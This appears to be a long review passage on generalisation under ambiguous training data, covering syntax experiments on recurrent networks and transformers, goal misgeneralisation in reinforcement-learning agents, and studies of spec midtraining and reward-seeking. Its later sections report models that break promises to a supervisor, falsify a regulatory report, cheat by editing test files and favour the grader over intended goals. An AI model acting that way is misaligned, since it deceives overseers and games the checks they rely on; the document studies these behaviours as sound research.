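McCoy and colleagues could partly explain the difference between GRUs and LSTMs. A GRU's internal values stay between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's values have no limit. Unlimited values help a network count words, which lets it track which auxiliary came first. Limiting these values in the LSTM with location-based attention raised its score from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54.

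### A second construction

The GRU's score of 0.78 looks like a preference for structure. To check, McCoy and colleagues gave all the designs the task of changing past-tense sentences to the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes *swims* if it agrees with the subject, *zebra*, but *swim* if it agrees with the nearest noun, *yaks*. The training sentences fitted both rules because their two nouns were either both singular or both plural.

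Every design that processed words in sequence now followed the nearest noun. No median score for the subject rule was above 0.05, even for the GRUs and SRNs that had moved the main auxiliary. Those networks' earlier choices therefore did not come from a general preference for structure, which an experiment on questions alone would not have shown.

Only one design followed the structural rule in both tasks, with scores of 0.99 for questions and 0.94 for tense. It combined words along the branches of the sentence's grammatical tree, which the researchers supplied, instead of processing them in order. It also got the whole question right 69% of the time, while the other designs were close to 0%.

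When the training set unambiguously supported the first-auxiliary rule, which is linear, the tree-based network learned it perfectly. Its choice on ambiguous data therefore reflected a preference rather than an inability to learn a linear rule. That choice depended on both the tree-shaped design and correct trees. With incorrect trees that always branched to the right, the network scored 0.05 and 0.07. A sequential GRU that received the correct structure as brackets in the text scored 0.35 and 0.00.

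McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning human-like grammar from text alone may require built-in syntactic structure. This was a reasonable conclusion from the results with recurrent networks, but later results with transformers are evidence against it.

### Does dropout explain the disagreement?

Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that a difference in dropout explains why their LSTMs preferred the hierarchical rule while McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs generalised linearly. McCoy and colleagues used a dropout probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and Kharitonov and Chaabouni say that learners shift to linear behaviour when dropout is low.

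Their own measurements don't show such a shift. These are the description lengths of the two rules in nats, where a lower number means a stronger preference:

| LSTM | Dropout | Hierarchical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 0 | 16.38 | 17.72 |
| Without attention | 0.2 | 11.09 | 19.87 |
| Without attention | 0.5 | 7.76 | 15.46 |
| With attention | 0 | 31.12 | 28.61 |
| With attention | 0.2 | 10.63 | 17.55 |
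| With attention | 0.5 | 6.58 | 14.30 |

(The figures for 0.5 are exactly a quarter of those in the paper's main results, which doesn't affect the comparison between rules.)

With no dropout, neither difference is statistically significant. At a dropout of 0.2, both LSTMs favour the hierarchical rule, though the difference is significant only for the one without attention. No LSTM run followed the linear rule perfectly at any setting. Low dropout therefore seems to weaken the hierarchical preference without producing a linear one.

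A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that the two tasks are very different. Both experiments call a rule "hierarchical", but in one the rule picks out the middle symbol of a short string, and in the other it picks out the main auxiliary of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues had already found that GRUs with the same settings followed the structural rule for questions and the linear one for tense. Training the question-forming LSTMs at several levels of dropout would be a direct test, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied dropout only in their own tasks.

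### Twenty tasks for pretrained models

Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) to find out how much text a pretrained model needs to read before it favours grammatical rules over superficial ones. It combines four linguistic features with five surface features:

| Type | Feature | Question about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? |
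| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Does it have an adjective? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it like "Sue is eager to sleep", not "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Does the main verb end in *-ing*? |
| Surface | Absolute position | Is the first word *the*? |
| Surface | Length | Is it longer than a set number of words? |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does it contain *the*? |
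| Surface | Relative position | Does *the* come before *a*? |
| Surface | Orthography | Is It Written Like This? |

Each pair of a linguistic and a surface feature gives one ambiguous task, for a total of 20. In every task, the model learns to sort sentences into two classes. A simplified version of one task has "Some students were reading the book" in the positive class and "Some students read a book" in the negative class. The model could tell them apart by whether the main verb is in the *-ing* form or by whether the sentence contains *the*. The test includes sentences like "Some students were reading a book", which has only the linguistic feature, and "Some students read the book", which has only the surface feature. In the actual task, the negative sentences have an *-ing* verb in a subordinate clause, so the model can't tell the classes apart by looking for *-ing* anywhere in the sentence.

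The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences, so a model cannot succeed by recognising a template. Another set uses the new templates but is still ambiguous. It tests whether a model can apply what it learned to the new templates, whichever rule it follows.

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on every task with three learning rates, for a total of 3,471 runs.

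Their linguistic bias score compares the model's answers with those of the linguistic rule, using a measure called the Matthews correlation. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct positive and negative answers under that rule, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong ones. Then

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The linguistic rule and the surface rule give opposite answers on every test sentence, so a model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If a model makes the same number of mistakes in each class, its score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of its answers that fit the linguistic rule. For example, if a is 0.9, the score is 0.8.

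### Control tasks and inoculation

A model that ignores a feature may be unable to detect it. Warstadt and colleagues therefore included nine *control tasks*, one for each feature, in which the training set is unambiguous. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control task at some learning rate, they discarded its results at that rate for every ambiguous task with that feature. In a balanced test, 0.7 corresponds to about 85% accuracy. They had also dropped some features during early experiments, such as whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings, which only RoBERTa-base could learn to identify.

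Most models did nearly perfectly on most control tasks after only a million words of pretraining. But models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction.

On the ambiguous tasks, however, all the models that Warstadt and colleagues had pretrained favoured the surface rules overall, even those pretrained on a billion words. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rules with any regularity, and it still often followed a surface rule. Models could therefore represent most of the linguistic features after far less pretraining than they needed to favour those features when generalising.

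Many models had the same surface bias, so the researchers used a method called *inoculation* to compare its strength. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences that fit the linguistic rule and contradict the surface rule. With 10,000 training sentences, that means 10, 30 or 100 replacements. A model has a weaker surface bias if fewer replacements are enough to change its behaviour.

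| Words of pretraining | Inoculation at which linguistic rules began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | around 0% |

Inoculation results depend on both a model's original preference and how quickly it learns from counterexamples, and so does description length. A model that needs only ten counterexamples might already have been close to the linguistic rule, or it might learn quickly from them. A model can also fit the inoculated training set perfectly by keeping the surface rule and memorising the exceptions.

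The trend from a million to a billion words is fairly convincing because it appears at several levels of inoculation. The step to 30 billion is harder to interpret. RoBERTa-base is a single model, and its linguistic bias could partly come from its additional training sources, such as news and web pages, or from its architecture, which was the largest in the study.

The results also depended heavily on the surface feature. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length, even without inoculation, but strongly favoured capitalisation over the linguistic feature. RoBERTa-base usually chose a linguistic rule even when the word *the* predicted every label in the training set. "Surface bias" is therefore an average over quite different preferences, and a different set of five features could have changed it a good deal.

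### What a score near zero hides

Suppose the test has 100 sentences, 50 with only the linguistic feature and 50 with only the surface feature. Many kinds of behaviour give a score of zero:

| What the model does | Positive answers, linguistic feature only | Positive answers, surface feature only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the linguistic rule | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the surface rule | 0 | 50 | −1 |
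| Guesses | about 25 | about 25 | about 0 |
| Uses the linguistic rule for short sentences and the surface rule for long ones | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Answers "positive" only if both features are present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers "positive" if either feature is present | 50 | 50 | 0 |

(The fourth row assumes that half the sentences in each group are short. For the last two rows, the formula divides by zero, and software usually reports the result as 0.)

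Of the models in the table, only the guesser has failed to learn a rule. The mixed, "both" and "either" rules all fit every training sentence, because positive training sentences have both features and negative ones have neither. These rules are ordinary, though they are not on the list of candidates. Counting the positive answers in each group is enough to identify the "both" and "either" rules. The additional ambiguous sentences help to identify guessing, since a guesser gets half of them wrong while the other models in the table get them all right. Finding a mixture requires splitting the answers by length or by whatever else might determine which rule the model uses.

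Warstadt and colleagues tested models pretrained on a million words on a task that paired irregular verbs with capitalisation. As inoculation increased, the models eventually stopped following the capitalisation rule, but they never began following the verb rule. The score doesn't show what they did instead.

Averaging over runs can also hide how individual runs behave. If half the runs score 1 and half score −1, their average is zero although every run follows a listed rule perfectly. *Sometimes I am a Tree* trained transformers on English questions, using 50 seeds for each of several training sets, and tested every network repeatedly during training. Some networks stabilized, and each of these ended up following the main-auxiliary rule on either 100% or 0% of the test questions. Others kept switching between the rules, even though all the networks did equally well on ordinary test questions.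 With some mixtures of training data, the stable networks split between the two extremes, so their average would have described none of them.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A large language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used it to run the ambiguous test on two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and text-davinci-002, which had additional training to follow instructions. Both models, tested in January 2023, are now many generations old.

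Each prompt had 16 examples, eight labeled 1 and eight labeled 0. In one case, the 1s were positive film reviews and the 0s were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then asked for the labels of reviews where sentiment and topic point to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They used 1,200 test items for each pair of features and averaged the results over three random sets of examples.

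Both models strongly favoured sentiment over most alternatives, including length, punctuation and the presence of the word *food*. On tasks that involve pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original model tended to use superficial features, like whether the texts shared words, while the instruction-trained model used the meaning. Neither model had a clear preference on comments labelled for toxicity.

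Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the less obvious feature, such as length or topic. Without any help, the original model's answers matched that feature 46.9% of the time on average and the instruction-trained model's matched it 30.5% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Addition to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | +15.6 | +24.4 |
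| An instruction that names the feature | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| An explanation after each example | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Some unambiguous examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

For text-davinci-002, explanations had a larger effect than examples that contradicted the other rule, but strong preferences were still hard to change. The model kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when the prompt asked it to use punctuation, and even when some examples contradicted sentiment.

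There were only two labels, and the two features always disagreed on the test items, so every answer counted for one feature or the other. This makes a result near 50%, as in the toxicity task, as hard to interpret as a bias score of zero. Si and colleagues suggest that the models may have had no strong preference on that task, but models following an unrelated rule would also score near 50%.

### Why transformers adopt structural rules

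In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank found that transformers trained on ambiguous grammar tasks like McCoy and colleagues' followed rules based on word order. In 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers did come to follow structural rules if training continued long after they had mastered the training set. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* attributes the conflict to what the networks had to predict. Petty and Frank's networks read a statement and predicted only the resulting question, while Murty's group used language modelling, in which the network also predicts every word of the statement.

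The researchers compared five training objectives on English and German questions, passive sentences, tense and simple agreement, with five seeds for each. Besides language modelling, the objectives were:

- producing the output sentence with a separate encoder and decoder, as in Petty and Frank's experiments
- predicting only the output sentence with a single network, known as prefix language modelling
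- choosing the correct auxiliary from a list
- filling in gaps in the output.

Only language modelling scored well on all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions, and some seeds reached 100%. The researchers then varied the size of the networks trained on the other objectives. The best average on English questions was 60%, from a 12-layer network that used prefix language modelling, and three of its five seeds scored 100%. This suggests that predicting the input words helps but is not always necessary.

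*Sometimes I am a Tree* gives a likely reason why it helps. Some of the statements that the networks only had to copy have a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Knowing that the subject is *unicorn*, several words earlier, helps a network predict *does*. None of the 50 runs learned the main-auxiliary rule when the researchers removed all such statements, but most runs learned it when these were the only statements to copy.

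Unfamiliarity with such subjects could explain part of this, but the tense task gave similar results. When only 5% of its training sentences had a clause after the subject, most runs did worse than chance on sentences with a phrase like "to the cabinet" in that position. When the share rose to 50%, most runs followed the subject rule.

So the transformers' structural preference depends partly on indirect evidence elsewhere in the training set, as Reali and Christiansen had argued about children. The result reflects the network, the training objective and the text together, not the transformer design alone.

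A network that ends up following one rule may still contain the other. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* examined a partly trained network that followed the main-auxiliary rule on about 30% of the test questions. The study switched off some of the network's attention heads, the components that let it draw on other words, without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a smaller network that always followed the main-auxiliary rule, while switching off a different set left one that always followed the first-auxiliary rule. Both smaller networks could still be found later in training, even when the whole network mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so switching off heads cannot produce these rules without training. It might still assemble a rule from parts of a trained network that don't normally work together.

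By contrast, networks with only one attention head per layer followed the main-auxiliary rule about 70% of the time on average, but the researchers found neither smaller network inside them. They don't know how these networks chose an auxiliary.

The paper also examines whether the structural rule is simpler. The researchers wrote several small grammars for the agreement task and gave each a probability based on its size and how well it predicts the training sentences. The table gives the log probabilities for a set of 120 sentence types. Values closer to zero are better, and the total is the sum of the other two values.

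| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |
| Any word type can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |

The linear grammar fits better than the hierarchical one by 23, but its size lowers its total by 252, so the hierarchical grammar has the higher total. With only 12 sentence types, the most permissive grammar has the highest total (−172), followed by the hierarchical grammar (−203) and the linear one (−220). The researchers report that transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the highest total.

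This explanation is attractive, and the ranking held for all 49 versions of the simplicity measure that they tried. But the measure counts the symbols and rules of a written grammar, and a correlation across a few artificial datasets can't establish whether a short grammar is also easy for a transformer to learn.

### Removing the evidence from real text

Two studies from 2026 trained language models on ordinary text after filtering out the sentences that would show which candidate rule is correct. For their cross-lingual test, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained small models on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese. In one condition, half of this text consisted of sentences that support structural agreement between subjects and verbs, while the other condition had no such sentences. The researchers then trained all the models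 on English text without these sentences, keeping the main layers of the network fixed so that only the representations of words could change.

The test asked which of two English sentences a model found more probable, where only one had the correct verb. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results on the larger of two tests, averaged over three seeds:

| First language | Without structural evidence | With structural evidence | Difference |
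|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | +5.45 |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | +1.68 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | +1.04 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | +0.53 |

The effect nearly disappeared when the two stages shared no vocabulary. Even with English in both stages, giving every word a new code in the second stage cut the gain from 5.45 points to 0.79. Sharing just 1,000 tokens raised it to 5.76. The structural preference the model had learned therefore transferred from one set of words to another mainly when the two sets had some words in common.

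These effects are small, and the German advantage did not appear in a second test on naturally occurring sentences, where the difference was −2.54 points. Most of the models scored close to 50%, so they had clearly not learned the structural rule, but they were not necessarily following the nearest noun either.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, studied the order of words before a noun. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" but not "fluffy two dogs". Words more closely related to the noun in meaning usually appear nearer to it, a pattern found in about 82% of the 576 languages in one survey. People who learn an artificial language from phrases with a single modifier also tend to follow this pattern when they first have to combine two modifiers.

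For a similar test of language models, the researchers took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and found noun phrases that combined demonstratives (such as *these*), numerals and adjectives. They rewrote each as several phrases with one modifier, so "two fluffy dogs" would become "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs". They trained models of three sizes, with five seeds each, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases, with the modifiers in the usual order in one phrase and reversed in the other. The models gave the usual order a higher probability in 76.0%, 73.3% and 70.0% of cases, from the smallest models to the largest.

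The preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral, as in "these two dogs", at 94% for the two smaller model sizes and 80% for the largest. People usually show the strongest preference for a demonstrative with an adjective, the combination for which the models' preference was weakest. The models may therefore prefer a similar order for different reasons.

One proposed reason is that adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numerals or demonstratives are, and a learner might put the most closely associated word next to the noun. Adjectives did have closer associations on average in the training text. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used the strength of these associations to predict the models' choices for individual phrases, the predictions were right only 52% to 54% of the time.

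The filter also left a possible clue in the text because it did not count *the* as a modifier. Phrases like "the two dogs" could remain, and a model might treat *these* as a similar word that comes first. That would help explain the strong preference for "these two dogs", but it would also predict a strong preference for "these fluffy dogs", and the models' preference there was weak.

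## Tests of which goal or value a trained system has learned

In the language experiments, each candidate rule specifies an answer for every input, so an experimenter can compare a model's answers with the rule's. For a reinforcement learning agent, the candidates are usually goals, such as reaching a coin, and a goal doesn't specify every move. An experimenter can use a goal to predict what an agent will do only if the agent is competent enough to achieve it. An agent that heads for a coin but falls into a pit gets the same score as one that ignores coins, so a test has to distinguish an agent that has lost its skill from one that is competently pursuing a different goal.

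### When two goals reward the same behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of ambiguity between goals. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions from what the agent can observe. Let U be the objective that training rewards, let V be some other objective, and let S be the set of conditions that occur in training. The training environment is ambiguous between U and V if, for every condition σ in S,

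{policies that maximise U under σ} = {policies that maximise V under σ}.

The two objectives don't have to give the same amount of reward, as long as the same policies maximise both. If V is 2U, this holds under all conditions, so no experiment could separate the objectives, and none is needed. V causes trouble when it diverges substantially from U, which means that under some new condition every policy that maximises V does very badly by U. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent maximises U in training, but under new conditions maximises V and does very badly by U.

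Friedl and colleagues then consider a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training, in an environment that is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V. They prove that the method could produce an agent that maximises V, because such an agent is optimal in training. Like the counting arguments about scheming, this result doesn't show how likely each goal is, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

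### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

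The training levels were consistent with the two obvious candidate goals, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", but also with "go to the wall". To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. So the actor's moves fitted "go right", the critic's estimates fitted "go to the wall", and neither fitted the goal the researchers had rewarded.

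Counting coins alone would have been misleading, because an agent moving right often runs into the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it was pursuing coins.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels removed the ambiguity and made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original finding and adds that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

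A small amount of disambiguating evidence is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it didn't need half of them. Neither training environment clearly meets the strict definition of ambiguity, yet agents in both learned to pursue something other than the reward.

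### Testing every pair of objects

An either-or test can also mislead if the experimenter chooses an unrepresentative pair. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it was following colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made many more comparisons and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. There were 12 training objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which was always red or black.

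For the tests, Brown and Young added another colour and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. For an agent trained on a single object, 253 of the pairs did not include that object. Training did not determine what the agent should do with those pairs, so its choices could have been erratic.

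To find out whether they were, the researchers tried to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object. In their model, the probability that an agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The model would fail for an agent that usually chose a cross over a ring, a ring over a plus and a plus over a cross, because no set of scores could reproduce all three preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

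The scores also show that earlier goals can persist. Agents trained on one object and then on another often remained attracted to features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the attraction to that feature and increased the attraction to the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of training. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level, say 1, and divides the increase equally between the two features. Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross:

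| Stage | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the black cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross is already worth 0.50 because of its shape, so black and cross gain only 0.25 each. At the end, the black cross is worth 1.00 and the red cross 1.25. The agent should therefore slightly prefer its old goal, the red cross, and choose it about 56% of the time. If the order of the stages were reversed, it would slightly prefer the black cross.

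The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in a larger version of the experiment. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

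Testing every pair can reveal things a single either-or test could miss, such as inconsistent preferences, attraction to objects unlike anything in training, and agents that go to neither object. It still assumes that the candidate goals are objects. An agent that always went to the nearer object would choose each about half the time, so its scores would make it look indifferent. Recording "neither" helps identify agents that don't pursue any of the objects, but the 89.73% figure doesn't measure how often agents went to neither object. It depends only on which object the agent chose more often, so an agent that chose A three times and B once in 100 attempts would count as preferring A.

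The experiment also used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single seed for each agent. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. This argument is reasonable for the overall patterns but gives less support to claims about any particular agent.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

The same question arises for language models, where the candidates may be values that explain a set of opinions. Some AI developers write a document, called a Model Spec or constitution, that describes how their models should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether training a model on text about such a document affects what it learns from later examples. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called *midtraining*, in which the model trains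 on synthetic documents that discuss its spec.

Researchers wrote two specs that endorsed the same cheese preferences for different reasons, one based on affordability and the other on an attachment to American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

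The two models generalised differently. The model with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model with the America spec endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers used four training seeds. They also tested models that had read the documents but received general instruction training instead of the cheese conversations. These models showed the values less strongly, so the cheese conversations contributed to the result, even though they couldn't determine which value a model would learn.

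The researchers point out a third interpretation of the conversations, that they express only preferences about cheese. A model that had learned only this would have no new reason to prefer cheap furniture or pro-American policies, so the tests could detect it, at least roughly, as a lack of change outside the subject of cheese. The changes that did occur outside that subject are evidence against this interpretation as a full explanation.

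Other values are harder to exclude. A model might have learned to prefer familiar, plain or mass-produced things, all of which tend to be cheap. A test that records only whether the model chooses the cheaper item can't distinguish these preferences from a preference for affordability. Choices between a cheap but unfamiliar item and an expensive but familiar one could separate affordability from familiarity. A test of tastes and political opinions could still miss an unrelated change, such as the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow task.

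The documents also make this a different kind of test from the coin experiment. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent no explanation of the coin's purpose, so its choice reflected the network, the training method and the game. The models in *Model Spec Midtraining* were trained on an explanation of the preferences before they saw any examples. The results show that earlier training can determine how a model interprets an ambiguous set of examples, but they give little evidence about which value a model would learn without the documents.

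### Pleasing the grader or doing what was intended

Some goals are hard to separate because they involve the training process. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If all the training labels are right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" fit the training data equally well. They differ only on code with faults that the engineer would miss.

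Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a general form of the second goal in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information that guides the model's behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows their intentions.

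Telling a model in a prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user wants another may not reveal which goal the model has learned. A capable model may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. Given such a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

They therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In some of these documents, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but leave out how AI models behave, because a model might simply copy behaviour it had read about.

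Changing one belief was not enough to show which goal a model had learned. If a model reads that the grader likes double quotes and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. This kind of inference occurred in early experiments, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain code style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the documents a model reads might also just make a style more prominent in its outputs.

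The final design puts two parties in conflict. One copy of a model reads that the grader G prefers a feature f while another party D prefers the opposite. A second copy reads the reverse. If R is the share of outputs with feature f, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. If the documents only made f more prominent, R would rise in both copies and the gap would stay near zero. The researchers usually report the difference in log-odds rather than in percentages, because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to change.

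They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a training run for OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and had no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's gap was clear in two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain in the other two.

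Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
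|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in the first condition as in the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early checkpoint. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

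The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so that figure doesn't mean the documents made it dishonest. Reading that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

### How well the grader test works

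Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's lean toward the grader. This is plausible, since the training did move the model toward users. Even so, the result means the method can fail to identify the party a model was trained to please.

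A stronger check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. For one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. The corresponding gaps for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned this form of cheating, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than a few tricks.

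The method compares only the parties that the researchers chose. They acknowledge that something else, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, might influence the models more than the grader does. They also list several other limits:

- Training on the documents may change more than the intended beliefs.
- A gap near zero may mean only that the documents didn't work.
- Most of the tests were short coding tasks, and the evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run.
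- The documents about one party may be more believable or memorable than those about another.

One of the transcripts that the researchers selected as examples shows the last problem. The late checkpoint recalls that the grader prefers single quotes but doesn't mention that the leadership prefers double quotes. If it had forgotten the leadership's preference, it was not choosing between the two parties. In a transcript from the promise test, however, the model recalls both preferences and follows the grader's.

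Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents can't explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint received the same documents. This argument holds if those differences affect all checkpoints equally. But a later checkpoint has had more exposure to graders and might recall documents about them more easily, which would widen the gap without any change in whom it tries to please. The researchers examined several such explanations, including better learning from documents and longer reasoning, and found none that adequately accounted for the results. Reward-seeking therefore seems the most likely explanation, though memory may account for part of the gap.

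### How stable the preferences are

An either-or choice between candidate goals shows what a system does in one situation. The maze and cheese experiments also show that the choice can depend on earlier training. More evidence is needed to call the preference a stable disposition, because a stable preference should persist when the trade-offs between the goals change or the system is trained further.

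*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) reports such tests on language models that assigned crews to trading ships. One group of models was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a set of rules called the Charter, which never mentions cost. Another group was trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

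When following the Charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, a large model that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This resembles the cheese result. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite approach, these rates fell to 13% and 46%.

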